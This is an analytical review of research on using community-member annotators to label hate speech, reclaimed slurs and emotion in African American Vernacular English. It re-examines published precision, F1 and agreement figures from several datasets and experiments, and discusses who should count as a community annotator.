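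Prejudice within a community is harder to deal with. Collins describes Black churches and families as places where women pass on hard-won knowledge, but adds that these institutions are not free from sexism. A majority vote among Black annotators can silence Black women or gay Black men, just as a general vote silences Black people. The best reply is to defer to annotators only on speech about their own group. Black annotators have a special claim to judge anti-Black speech, but this gives them no authority over speech about disability, and a post about Black women calls for Black women's labels in particular.

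Sometimes a post has two groups of ingroup annotators, and they may disagree. If a Black comedian posts a joke in AAVE about gay men, speakers of the dialect may hear affectionate teasing while gay men hear a familiar insult. Asking AAVE speakers what the words mean and gay men whether the joke demeans them removes some of the conflict. Black gay men can answer both questions, though Collins doubts that belonging to a greater number of oppressed groups necessarily gives someone a better view of oppression.

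Fazelpour and Fleisher also want annotators to give reasons and respond to one another, which could bring out facts that one side had missed. If the two groups continue to disagree, the platform still has to decide, and none of the three arguments establishes which group should prevail.

### Identity is not the same as expertise

Treating people's identity as expertise can reduce them to that identity. Researchers who hire a gay man to represent gay people may expect him to have opinions on matters he has never considered. The identity categories are often crude too. *The Consensus Trap* criticises annotation research for forcing complex identities into binary or coarse racial categories. Chance and colleagues see a need to centre the communities that hate speech harms, but they expected little agreement within a community about texts that contain slurs.

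Fazelpour and Fleisher reply that a standpoint is something people achieve. It consists of concepts and habits of attention that people develop by reflecting on oppression together and resisting it. A Black woman with this standpoint may notice that praise for a "strong Black woman" can carry a harmful stereotype. Other Black women may lack the standpoint, and people outside the group can acquire it by working with the group. Adding annotators from the right demographic may therefore achieve little, so Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest partnerships with community leaders and advocacy organisations instead.

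The experiment in *Activating the Annotator* gives this some support. Recruiting people for relevant experience had not changed their harm ratings, but asking them to reflect on their own experience did. Munir and colleagues had 60 of the 104 annotators discuss that experience with a chatbot before labelling. These annotators gave an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the rest, and the increase was larger among people who had not been recruited for relevant experience. Munir and colleagues recognise that the conversation may have led annotators to think the researchers expected to find harm. They argue against this explanation because a shared hint should have raised agreement, but agreement fell.

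Labels cannot count against the idea of an achieved standpoint if researchers can dismiss any member who finds a post harmless as someone who has not achieved it. Recruiting through advocacy groups also selects people by their politics, which makes it hard to separate the effects of experience and activism, as in Waseem's study.

### Speech by the group and speech about it

The case for ingroup labels is strongest for texts that members write themselves. The meaning of a dialect phrase or a reclaimed slur depends on how members use it, so fluent members are best placed to judge it. Members also suffer when a model removes a harmless post. Developers therefore have good reason to use ingroup labels as the reference labels for these texts, unless the post attacks another group.

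Members of a group have a strong claim to set the standard for speech about them, but other people's judgement matters too. Members are likely to have met the stereotypes before, and the attacks a model misses hurt them most. But the meaning of a coded insult also depends on the people who use it, and a researcher who has spent years reading extremist forums may recognise a phrase that most of its targets have never seen. People whose posts are wrongly removed, who are often outside the group, also have a stake. Developers should therefore score the model separately against members' labels and look closely at posts where those labels differ from other people's, but they have no good reason to discard the other labels.

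Fleisig and colleagues describe a spectrum from "expert-driven" labelling, in which only well-informed people's labels count, to "democratic" labelling, in which everyone's labels count equally. Judging what a post means is mostly a task for experts, who include fluent members of the community. Decisions about what a website should allow fall closer to the democratic end, where members are entitled to a real say in the rules but not to write them alone.

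## How does a model's measured performance change when community members supply the labels?

Models tend to score badly against community labels on reclaimed slurs and on African American Vernacular English. It is hard to say how much of this is due to who the annotators were, because in most of the studies either nobody outside the community labelled the same texts or the researchers did not score the models against the outsiders' labels.

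### The same posts with two assumed authors

Dorn and colleagues built QueerReclaimLex, a collection of reclaimed slurs, from the tweets of about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their Twitter profiles. They chose 109 tweets that seemed to use an LGBTQ slur without contempt, and turned each into a template by replacing the slur with a blank. Filling every blank with each of eight slurs gave 872 posts. Six transgender and non-binary annotators, recruited through the organisation Queer in AI, labelled the posts, with two annotators per post.

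The annotators judged 15.5% of the posts harmful when they assumed the author belonged to the group the slur names (an ingroup author), and 82.4% when they assumed the author did not (an outgroup author). When they judged an ingroup author's post harmful, it was usually because the author had applied the slur to somebody else. They were more forgiving of outgroup authors who quoted a slur, recalled an incident or spoke up against an insult.

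Part of this gap comes from the instructions. Nine of the eleven criteria for harm, including using a slur as an insult and spreading a negative stereotype, applied only to outgroup authors. The other two, causing reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system, applied to everyone. The annotators might well have drawn a similar distinction unprompted, but nobody knows how sharp it would have been.

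Whatever the source of this gap, a program that sees only the text cannot be right much more than two-thirds of the time across both assumed authors. About two-thirds of the posts change from harmless to harmful when the assumed author changes. The program gives each post the same label in both cases, so it must get one of them wrong.

### Why precision collapses

Dorn and colleagues tested two toxicity classifiers (Perspective and the open-source Detoxify) and three language models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral). They first gave the language models a prompt with the annotators' definition of harm and the post, but nothing about its author.

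Scored against the labels for ingroup authors, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.18, so it found nearly every harmful post, but 82% of the posts it flagged were harmless. Against the labels for outgroup authors, its recall was only 0.64, but its precision was above 0.78. The other models also had low precision for ingroup authors and high precision for outgroup authors. The plain prompt did not mention the author, so only the labels and some of the posts differed between the two cases. The researchers scored 752 posts for ingroup authors and 641 for outgroup authors.

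Precision depends on how common harm is. A program that flagged every post would have a precision of about 0.16 if 15.5% of posts were harmful, and 0.82 if 82.4% were. Its F1 would be about 0.27 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. GPT-3.5's F1 for ingroup authors was 0.30, barely better than flagging everything. For outgroup authors, none of the five models had a higher F1 than flagging everything would, so their high precision there doesn't show that they can tell harmful posts from harmless ones.

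Dorn and colleagues also chose tweets in a way that made poor results more likely. They looked for tweets that Detoxify already rated as highly toxic, so Detoxify was bound to flag many of them, and Perspective was trained on similar data. The results show that these programs can fail on harmless uses of slurs, but not how often this happens across all posts by non-binary people.

The templates provide better evidence that the models relied on keywords, since eight versions of a sentence differ only in the slur. The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels, but at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores with the plain prompt. This comparison doesn't depend on how common harm is or on where a researcher sets the threshold for flagging.

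### Telling the model who wrote the post

Dorn and colleagues then tried two other prompts. One added a sentence stating whether the post's author was an ingroup member. The other also gave four worked examples, each with a post, its author's identity, a harm score and a step-by-step explanation. The table shows F1 for each prompt.

| Model | Ingroup author: plain | Identity stated | Worked examples | Outgroup author: plain | Identity stated | Worked examples |
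|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Stating the author's identity helped GPT-3.5 with both ingroup and outgroup authors. It helped Llama 2 only with outgroup authors, and made Mistral worse with them. Worked examples raised Llama 2's precision for ingroup authors from 0.19 to 0.40, but most of the posts it flagged were still harmless. The models could make some use of the author's identity, but a real website would seldom know it.

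Both annotators agreed that 464 posts made the author's identity plain, for example by using "us" for the group. No model reached an F1 above 0.24 on these posts with any prompt, which Dorn and colleagues present as their most striking result. They conclude that the models do worst on the posts where the context is clearest.

I don't think the F1 scores support that conclusion. Every recall figure for these posts is a multiple of one-fifteenth, so there were probably only 15 harmful posts among the 464. When harm is that rare, even a modest rate of false alarms produces more wrong flags than correct ones. Suppose a model catches 95% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 60% of harmless ones. Its precision would be 0.23 if 15.5% of posts were harmful, but 0.05 if only 15 in 464 were, so it would seem much worse even though its error rates were the same.

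If there were 15 harmful posts, the published precision and recall are enough to work out roughly how many harmless posts each model flagged:

| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless posts flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.10 | about 60% |
| Llama 2, plain | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.11 | about 45% |
| Perspective | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.13 | about 18% |
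| Mistral, plain | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.15 | about 28% |
| Llama 2, worked examples | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.23 | about 15% |
| Mistral, worked examples | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.24 | about 5% |

GPT-3.5 and Perspective have almost the same F1, but GPT-3.5 would be about three times as likely to flag a harmless post that uses a reclaimed slur. Mistral with worked examples wrongly flagged only about one in 20 harmless posts, but it missed 10 of the 15 harmful ones. An F1 of 0.24 does not show whether a model wrongly flags many harmless posts or only a few.

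### Newer tests of reclaimed slurs

GPT-3.5 was released in 2022, and Llama 2 and the first Mistral model in 2023. Developers have since replaced all three. Two sets of results from 2026 cover newer systems, though neither includes the best models of late 2026.

*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition at EVALITA, an Italian evaluation campaign for language technology. The dataset has 4,983 social media texts in Italian, Spanish and English that contain terms related to LGBTQ people. Nineteen teams built systems to decide whether each text used the term in a reclaimed way. Five people labelled each text, and the majority label became the reference label. The organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ, so the reference labels combine judgements from people inside and outside the community.

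The systems scored higher when the annotators agreed more. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for reclaimed texts and the F1 for all other texts.

| Language | Share of texts reclaimed | Krippendorff's alpha | Best macro F1 from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 19% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 15% | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| English | 9% | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Always answering "not reclaimed" would give a macro F1 of about 0.48 in English, so 0.64 is a modest improvement. The winning English system used Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, with a database of reclaimed terms. But the annotators agreed so little (alpha of 0.16) that it is unclear what a better system should have learned. Five different annotators would probably have labelled a noticeably different set of texts as reclaimed.

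The high Italian score may not reflect much understanding either. In the Italian test set, "trans" appeared in 451 texts labelled "not reclaimed" and only five labelled "reclaimed", while some playful respellings of a slur appeared only in reclaimed texts. A system could score well by memorising the label that goes with each word. Ferrando and colleagues also searched for words such as "pride" and "rainbow" to find reclaimed uses, and they warn that systems may have learned to rely on these cues instead of the writer's intent.

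For Italian and Spanish, teams could also use the author's profile biography. The organisers expected this to help because reclamation depends on who is speaking. Teams entered some systems both with and without biographies. More than half of these did worse with biographies, and the largest gain was about 0.03. Biographies such as "Music lover" mostly added noise.

In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) had a language model judge from the tweet and biography whether each author seemed to be affiliated with the LGBTQ community, then trained a second model to detect the same signals. Adding the second model gave a macro F1 of 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler system. Neither difference was statistically significant.

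Their counts suggest one reason why identity adds so little. The language model classified 430 of the Italian authors as affiliated, but only 207 of the texts were reclaimed, so even if affiliated authors had written all 207, more than half of their texts would not be reclaimed. Members of a community also quote slurs, argue about them and use the same words as plain descriptions. Knowing that the author is a member makes a hostile reading less likely, but a model still has to determine from the post how the word is used.

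### Moderation systems and community labels

The other new test, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), uses reference labels from community members alone. It covers 300 English posts from the IYKYK collection, 100 each for the n-word, an anti-gay slur (the "f-word") and a sexist slur (the "b-word"). At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, again assuming that its author belonged to that community. Chance and Chang compared the majority label with the output of four moderation systems, four general language models and Perspective.

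The models agreed poorly with the labels, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. For the n-word, only Llama 3 had a positive kappa, at 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only two systems did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to their prompts. Perspective was among the weakest systems.

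WildGuard, a moderation system from the research institute AllenAI, produced the most extreme result, flagging every reclaimed post. However, its developers built it to spot harmful requests to chatbots, and the posts were not requests, so Chance and Chang had to treat a "harmful request" verdict as "derogatory". The result is a good reason not to use WildGuard on social media posts, but weaker evidence of how well it does its intended job.

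The annotators could label a post as one of two kinds of reclamation or as "neither", and Chance and Chang treated "neither" as derogatory. But a post that quotes a slur or discusses its history may be neither reclaimed nor derogatory, and a model that sensibly called such a post harmless would be marked wrong.

The source of the posts may also have affected agreement, since 141 of the 300 came from DynaHate, a collection whose writers tried to fool a hate speech classifier. Such posts could push agreement down to chance or below. But they can't easily explain why the n-word had the worst results, because the b-word had the most DynaHate posts and the highest agreement.

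Adding definitions to the prompt raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two moderation systems, and lowered it for Llama 3 and another general model. Chance and Chang argue that definitions mostly change how a model justifies its answer. With the definitions, the models' explanations repeated their wording whichever label the model gave, and no longer mentioned details such as the affectionate tone of a post.

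The clearest numbers are for ShieldGemma, a moderation system from Google. When Chance and Chang added a line to its policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute the rise to a uniform drop in its scores, with no better separation of reclaimed from derogatory posts. But the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so separation did improve slightly. The new F1 is still below the roughly 0.74 that always answering "reclaimed" would give.

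General language models have improved much since GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 came out in 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated this test on their successors. I expect the newest models to do better, at least when the post contains clues about the author.

### Anger in African American Vernacular English

Community labels can also change the results for programs that aren't built to detect harm. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested programs that detect emotions in text. Researchers use them to study public opinion and well-being, and companies have applied them to mental health and hiring.

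The team started with 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area, posted between 2010 and 2014. They scored each tweet for dialect density, or how strongly it shows features of AAVE, such as the habitual "be" in "I be out every Friday" and the missing verb in "She a nurse". A program checks for each feature, puts the results on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages them. The team then sampled 875 tweets, about half with a density of at least 0.07 and the rest below it. They treated the lower-density tweets as General American English (GAE), the variety without marked regional or ethnic features.

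Twelve people labelled the sample of tweets for seven emotions, rating each as absent, slight or strong. Three were African American speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and nine did not speak the dialect. Everyone's labels counted, except on tweets with a high dialect density, where only the three AAVE speakers' labels did.

The paper describes the rule for combining labels in two ways. Under the first, an emotion is present if both annotators see at least a slight trace of it, or if one sees it strongly. Under the second, the most frequent label is used, and a tie between "absent" and "strong" becomes "slight", which counts as present. The rules agree when one of two annotators chooses "absent" and the other "strong". With three or more annotators, a single "strong" is enough under the first rule but is outvoted under the second.

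Dorn and colleagues call these labels "silver" because the usual term, "gold", might suggest that a few people can speak for a whole community. The term is apt, since one AAVE speaker decided the labels for 24% of the dialect-heavy tweets and two decided the rest. Tweets that were not dialect-heavy had an average of 3.4 annotators each.

Among tweets with no anger according to the silver labels, SpanEmo, a popular BERT-based emotion classifier, detected anger in 25% of those in GAE and 60% of those in AAVE. GPT-4o-mini had a much lower false-positive rate, averaging 12%, but its rate was 2.8 times as high on AAVE as on GAE, which implies roughly 7% on GAE and 20% on AAVE. It was also four times as likely to miss joy in AAVE tweets as in GAE tweets.

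SpanEmo's rates are so high partly because the team counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo scored it at 0.05 or above. A higher threshold would lower both percentages and might change the gap between them. The threshold can't explain the whole pattern, because it doesn't affect GPT-4o-mini, which named the emotions directly.

None of this is visible in the usual averages. Across all the emotions, SpanEmo's precision was 0.33 on the full sample and 0.35 on the AAVE tweets, and its recall was 0.82 and 0.79. GPT-4o-mini's averages also barely differed between the two. Predicting anger too often and joy too rarely can leave an average almost unchanged, so a developer who checked only overall precision and recall for each dialect would have missed the problem.

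### Would outgroup labels close the gap?

The 25% and 60% scores differ in both the dialect of the tweets and the people who labelled them, so some of the gap could come from differences between annotators. The simplest check is to score SpanEmo on the AAVE tweets again, using labels from people who don't speak the dialect. Dorn and colleagues have those labels, since they compare the two groups' answers on these tweets, but they don't report the resulting score.

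The AAVE speakers marked more anger than the outgroup annotators did, in both kinds of tweet. Disgust on AAVE tweets was the only emotion that the outgroup annotators marked more often. These results don't fit well with the expectation that the gap would shrink because outsiders hear anger where AAVE speakers hear banter. If the outgroup annotators found fewer angry tweets, more of SpanEmo's anger flags could count as false alarms under their labels.

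Other results suggest the opposite. The better-performing models agreed more closely with outgroup annotators than with AAVE speakers about anger, joy and disgust. Certain words also influenced the outgroup's labels more. The n-word, for example, had an average effect on emotion labels of 0.29 among outgroup annotators, 0.17 among AAVE speakers and 0.20 among the models. So the outgroup may have marked fewer tweets as angry, but more of the ones that the models also marked. SpanEmo's 60% could rise or fall depending on this overlap, and we can't tell which from the published figures.

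An invented example shows what a full comparison would look like. Suppose both groups labelled all the tweets, and a model had these false positive rates for anger:

| | AAVE speakers' labels | Other annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|
| AAVE tweets | 60% | 45% |
| GAE tweets | 30% | 25% |

The gap between the dialects is 30 points in the first column and 20 in the second. The silver labels combine the AAVE figure from the first column with a GAE figure mostly from the second, which gives a gap of nearly 35 points. A developer would want to know all four numbers. If the gap disappeared in the second column, the obvious remedy would be to collect labels from AAVE speakers. If it stayed, even ordinary annotators' labels would show that the model had a problem.

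The two sets of tweets differ in vocabulary as well as grammar. The n-word and compounds ending in "-ass" are among the features that raise a tweet's dialect density, so the AAVE half probably contains more strong language. Any program that links swearing with anger would do worse on that half. That is still a failure for people who swear affectionately, but it is a different fault from misreading the habitual "be" and would need a different fix.

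Dorn and colleagues also ran most of the models on all 2.7 million tweets and compared the predicted emotions in each Los Angeles neighbourhood with its racial makeup. Predicted anger rose with the share of African American residents (correlation 0.27) and fell with the share of White residents (−0.51). Predicted joy had a slight negative correlation with the African American share (−0.10).

A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of the variation between neighbourhoods. More importantly, nobody labelled these millions of tweets, so the correlation could reflect the models' errors, real differences in what people were tweeting about, or both. Two of the models that showed the pattern for anger, Llama 3.1 and a small DeepSeek model, had barely agreed with human annotators of either group. The map is best read as a warning that if a city used such a program to compare the mood of its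 neighbourhoods, errors in reading AAVE could make Black neighbourhoods look angrier than they are.

### How much of a low score is ordinary disagreement?

With only one or two annotators per tweet, some of the apparent false alarms must be annotators' slips. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to estimate how common slips are. It defines a person's primary label as the one they would choose most often if they could judge the same text repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers. Slips and passing changes of mind are labels that differ from it.

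Some annotators in Civil Comments rated the same comment twice, and their answers can be used to estimate how often people depart from their primary label, the one they would usually give. If a person does this with probability p on each rating, the two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), because exactly one of them must be a departure. In one group of disputed comments, repeat answers differed 29.1% of the time, which gives a p of about 0.18. The average p across the collection was 0.12.

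Gordon and colleagues use p to correct the share of annotators who chose each label. With two possible labels, the formula is:

corrected share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

The method removes some of the minority's votes as likely slips and treats the rest as sincere disagreement. If six of ten annotators call a comment toxic and p, the chance that a label is a slip, is 0.18, it corrects the toxic share from 60% to about 66%. It then scores the model against all the remaining opinions instead of the majority's alone.

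The scores drop sharply. A model for Civil Comments had an AUC of 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against individual opinions, and its recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499. Even a hypothetical model that always matched the majority would have an AUC of only about 0.73. This is because, if three in ten people sincerely find a comment toxic, a model that matches the majority label of "not toxic" is still wrong for those three. On a task with clear answers, such as choosing the right sense of a word, the accuracy of a model that always matched the majority fell only to 99.7%.

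A low score against community labels therefore needs to be compared with the model's score against other people's labels. Annotators disagree about toxicity even within one group, so any model that gives a single answer will disagree with many of them. If community members disagreed as much as the Civil Comments annotators did, an AUC of 0.73 against their individual labels would be about the best a model could achieve. That score would be evidence of a problem for the community only if the model scored clearly higher against other people's individual labels.

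The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the emotion results. Suppose 30% of AAVE tweets are truly angry, a model detects anger perfectly, and a single annotator mislabels 12% of tweets. The annotator will miss some angry tweets, and the model's correct answers on those will count as false positives, so the model would appear to have a false positive rate of about 5.5%. Taking the majority vote of three such annotators would lower the rate to about 2%. Annotators may make more mistakes on anger than on toxicity, but these mistakes are unlikely to explain a difference of 35 points.

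Gordon and colleagues' correction can't distinguish a slip from the sincere view of a small community's only member on a panel. If one annotator in ten objects to a comment, and the estimated rate of slips (p) for comments of that kind is 0.1 or more, the corrected share of objections is zero. African Americans would make up about one in ten annotators on many panels that mirror the US population, so the method could remove the objection of the only person who recognised a coded insult. Researchers could avoid this by estimating slips and scoring the model separately for each group. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their scores will be misleading if the annotators don't represent the people the model affects.

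### What would count as evidence of unfairness?

A high error rate on one community's posts is a reason to fix a model, but showing that the model is unfair requires a comparison with other people's posts. QueerReclaimLex has no comparison group, because non-binary people wrote all of the original tweets. Dorn and colleagues suggest replacing the slurs with neutral terms such as "gay", which would show how much of the error comes from the slurs. Another useful comparison would be harmless posts by other people that contain swearing. If a model flagged those just as often, it would be too strict with everyone rather than biased against gender-queer people.

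QueerReclaimLex also varies the assumed author while keeping the annotators the same. It can therefore show that a model ignores context that members consider decisive, but not that the model scores lower against members' labels than it would against outsiders' labels. Dorn and colleagues wanted to collect labels from ordinary crowdworkers later, which would allow a direct comparison. ModelCitizens already has labels from ingroup and outgroup annotators for the same content, so it is better suited to measuring the effect of changing the annotators.

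The three slurs in Chance and Chang's test allow a comparison between communities, and the result for the n-word is worrying. But a different set of people labelled the posts for each slur, the posts came from different mixtures of sources, and there were only 100 posts per slur. I would therefore treat the ranking as a reason to collect more data on Black speakers' use of the n-word, and not yet as an estimate of how much worse the systems work for them.

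Even with perfect labels, evaluators would have to choose which errors to equalise across communities. Suppose a model catches 80% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones in two communities, but harmful posts make up 30% of the first community's posts and 5% of the second's. A harmless post is equally likely to be flagged in both. Yet about 63% of flagged posts would be harmful in the first community, compared with 17% in the second, where moderators would mostly be removing posts that members consider fine. Members of the second community could reasonably ask for a higher flagging threshold, even if the model then missed more harmful posts.

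## Who qualifies as a community annotator?

In most projects, people qualify by saying they belong to the group. Some projects also ask for fluency in a dialect, experience of abuse, a background in activism, or membership of the specific subgroup that a slur targets. These criteria select different people, so two datasets with "community labels" can draw on different kinds of knowledge.

Self-identification is the easiest criterion to apply on a large scale. Goyal and colleagues used it as a proxy for expertise because activists are hard to find and expensive, whereas companies that supply annotators can assemble panels by identity.

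How strictly to define a community annotator depends partly on the task. According to *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023), researchers who leave the definition of hate partly to annotators benefit from recruiting people with an "insider perspective", while a precise codebook already removes much of the subjectivity. Annotators who follow such a codebook still have to recognise the insults.

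### Speaking the dialect

An African American annotator may not speak AAVE. According to ORAAL's *What is African American Language?*, a guide by linguists at the University of Oregon, some African Americans speak a variety closer to mainstream White English, and some AAVE speakers are not African American. A project that screens annotators by ethnicity will therefore admit some people who have to guess what a phrase means and turn away some who speak the dialect.

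Goyal and colleagues saw part of this problem. They recruited "African American" annotators instead of "Black" ones because they thought this group was more likely to include AAVE speakers. The distinction is real. For example, one of the people who labelled posts containing the n-word for Chance and colleagues had grown up in Nigeria, where other slurs were more common. But Goyal and colleagues screened annotators on toxicity, not dialect, so nobody knows how many of them spoke AAVE.

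The same gap makes it harder to interpret Sap and colleagues' finding that annotators' race did not affect their ratings of AAVE posts. Race may have been the wrong thing to measure. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting speakers of the dialect, people who understand that it isn't inherently toxic, or people primed to think that it isn't. The first option selects annotators for their knowledge of the dialect, but the other two come close to selecting them for the answer they will give.

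Some projects check both ethnicity and fluency. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) had four annotators rewrite texts in mainstream English, all of whom identified as African American and as speakers of African American Language. They were also all university students aged 20 to 28, so they may not have known how older or less educated speakers talk.

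Other projects choose annotators mainly for their fluency. *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022) used six hired annotators, all native speakers of Rioplatense Spanish, the variety spoken around Buenos Aires and Montevideo, because hate speech relies on local jargon. Four of the six were women or LGBTI people, groups that hate speech targets. Fluency would help any of the six understand a local insult for migrants, but not how a migrant feels on reading it.

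### Experience of abuse, and activism

Belonging to a group doesn't guarantee that someone has experienced abuse aimed at it, and people outside the group can experience that abuse too. For example, a Sikh man whom strangers abuse because they think he is Muslim knows a good deal about anti-Muslim abuse.

*Hatemoji* (2021), a test of whether classifiers detect hate expressed with emoji, reports that seven of its 11 annotators had been targets of online abuse and that ten had seen it happen to others. This is more informative than a list of ethnicities, but it leaves out what the abuse was about. Being attacked for one's religion gives no special insight into jokes about disabled people. Researchers who ask annotators about abuse should also ask which identity it targeted.

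Activists are more likely to know the vocabulary and arguments of the people who attack their group. *The Uli Dataset* (2023), a collection of gendered abuse in Hindi, Tamil and English, used 16 annotators, most of them active in research or activism on gender and sexuality in India. They belonged to affected groups, worked with them, or had suffered abuse themselves. *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* (2025), by contrast, used trans or non-binary annotators with experience of trans activism.

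Each extra requirement selects better-informed annotators but leaves fewer of them. In the TikTok study, one person labelled all 300 videos and a second labelled 50 of them as a check, so the reference labels are largely one activist's judgement. As with Waseem's activists, nobody can separate the effect of the annotator's identity from the effect of their politics.

*ALTO* (2026), a collection of online abuse of women in African and Levantine languages, has perhaps the longest list of requirements. Annotators had to be women and native speakers, belong to or consult for a partner civil society organisation, and complete training. Each language had two annotators, and an expert who had previously worked on gendered disinformation research settled their disagreements.

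Sometimes a project can't satisfy all its criteria. For *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments* (2021), members of LGBT+ societies labelled the English comments. Many Tamil speakers refused to take part because they feared people would assume they were LGBT+. The researchers eventually accepted LGBT+ people or allies and trained them with YouTube videos. An ally who speaks Tamil is probably a better judge of Tamil insults than a gay man who doesn't, but the Tamil labels may then reflect allies' judgments, so they don't represent the same thing as the English labels.

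### The group that a word insults

A gay man would qualify for an LGBTQ annotator pool, but he has no obvious authority to judge uses of a slur for trans women. Even if he has heard it often, he doesn't belong to the group it targets, so it isn't his to reclaim.

Dorn and colleagues defined the ingroup separately for each slur, as the people its neutral equivalent names. The ingroup for a slur against lesbians, for example, is lesbians. However, their six annotators qualified on a broader criterion, as transgender and non-binary people. Of the four who answered an optional survey about themselves, all identified with "queer", two with a slur for lesbians, two with a slur for gay men, and one with a slur for trans people.

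Two annotators labelled each post. If the two people who skipped the survey did not identify with the slur for trans people, and pairs were formed at random, about two-thirds of the posts containing the slur would have had no annotator who identified with it. Two of the four people who answered the survey described themselves as transgender, but only one identified with the slur, so belonging to the group a word names does not always mean accepting the word.

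Chance and colleagues interviewed a trans annotator who had labelled posts containing an anti-gay slur. The annotator did not reclaim the word and saw it as outgroup language that belonged more to cisgender gay men (men whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth). But interviewees also described the slur as a catch-all insult for queer and trans people, so a trans person can be a target of it without belonging to the group that reclaims it. A researcher should therefore ask gay men whether a gay man's use of the word is friendly, and ask trans people how it affects them when a stranger shouts it.

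*TIDEs*, by Lameiro, Dunagan and colleagues, took the narrower approach of building a transphobia dataset labelled by trans and non-binary people. Results for a broad queer community can hide differences between subgroups. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two toxicity classifiers on harmless examples of queer slang. One wrongly flagged 7.8% of them, most often gay men's slang, and the other wrongly flagged 31.2%, most often bisexual women's slang. A panel of gay men would be well placed to spot the first classifier's mistakes, but might make some of the same mistakes as the second.

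Annotators can also judge the limits of their own knowledge. Chance and colleagues let people who belonged to several communities choose which slur to label. One annotator working on the sexist slur declined to label posts that named groups the annotator did not belong to. Letting annotators skip posts produces fewer labels, but a missing label is better than a guess that researchers later treat as a community's view. Annotators left 11.7% of answers blank for the sexist slur, compared with 0.6% for the n-word, though some of those blanks had other causes, such as posts that used the word to mean a dog.

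### Does screening for lived experience change the labels?

In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir and colleagues combined screening for lived experience with the chatbot conversation that raised harm ratings. They recruited 104 annotators in the United States and Canada through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They selected half for having experience relevant to the posts they would label (on immigration, religion or gender) and half for lacking it. In each half, 30 people had the conversation before labelling and 22 did not.

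The conversation began with a short story about a local dispute, such as a town meeting on housing for migrants. A chatbot then asked about the participant's life, for at most five turns. The questions covered seven topics, including class, language, race and disability, without naming them. A language model turned the answers into a first-person account of about 170 words, which the participant could reread while labelling. The control group went straight to the posts, and their introduction did not mention lived experience.

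Everyone labelled ten of the 30 posts, rating harm from 1 to 5, explaining each rating in at least 50 words, and scoring how relevant the post felt to their identity. These were the average harm ratings:

| | No conversation | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Screened for experience | 2.88 | 3.16 |
| Screened for no experience | 2.68 | 3.08 |

The overall rise with the conversation, from 2.78 to 3.12, was statistically significant (p = .029), but the difference between the two screened groups was not (p = .61). Munir and colleagues conclude that lived experience behaves more like a state that a task can activate than like a fixed attribute.

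The data support a weaker conclusion, that screening for relevant experience could have no effect or an effect as large as the conversation's. Averaged over both columns, people with relevant experience rated the posts 0.13 points more harmful than people without it. The p-value for the conversation implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points for a comparison of this size. The effects of screening and the conversation do not differ significantly.

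The screening was also crude. Any woman, non-binary person or person who was not heterosexual counted as having experience of gender issues. Some of the posts were about women's sports and the number of genders, topics on which a trans woman and a gay man may have very different experience. The reported demographics imply that none of the 12 people who passed this screening were heterosexual, but they don't show how many were trans. Five of the 12 people classed as outsiders on religion said they had direct personal experience of the topic.

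### Did participants give the answers that seemed expected?

Munir and colleagues' main evidence that participants were not simply following a hint is that agreement fell, from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.111 to 0.066. But a hint raises agreement only if most people act on it in the same way. If two participants would both have rated a post 3, and only one takes the hint and rates it 5, they now disagree. Agreement also rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.096, for the immigration posts, which more than half of the participants worked on. The fall came from the religion and gender posts, where each group being compared had 12 people.

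The results for gender are better evidence that people were not just responding to a hint. The average harm rating of posts purely about gender barely changed (2.94 without the conversation and 2.88 with it), but the ratings became more spread out. People trying to please the researchers would have pushed the average up. The average for posts purely about religion did rise, from 2.53 to 3.33, with little change in spread, as we would expect if people had taken a hint.

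The opening stories may account for some of this contrast. The religion story described a bakery that faced hostile reviews and a boycott for celebrating a minority's holiday. The gender story described a campus argument in which both sides complained of unfair treatment. Munir and colleagues wrote the stories to be neutral, but reading about the bakery may make people more ready to see hostility in the next post. The control group read no story, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the story from that of the conversation. A control group that read the story and then chatted about something unrelated would help separate the two effects.

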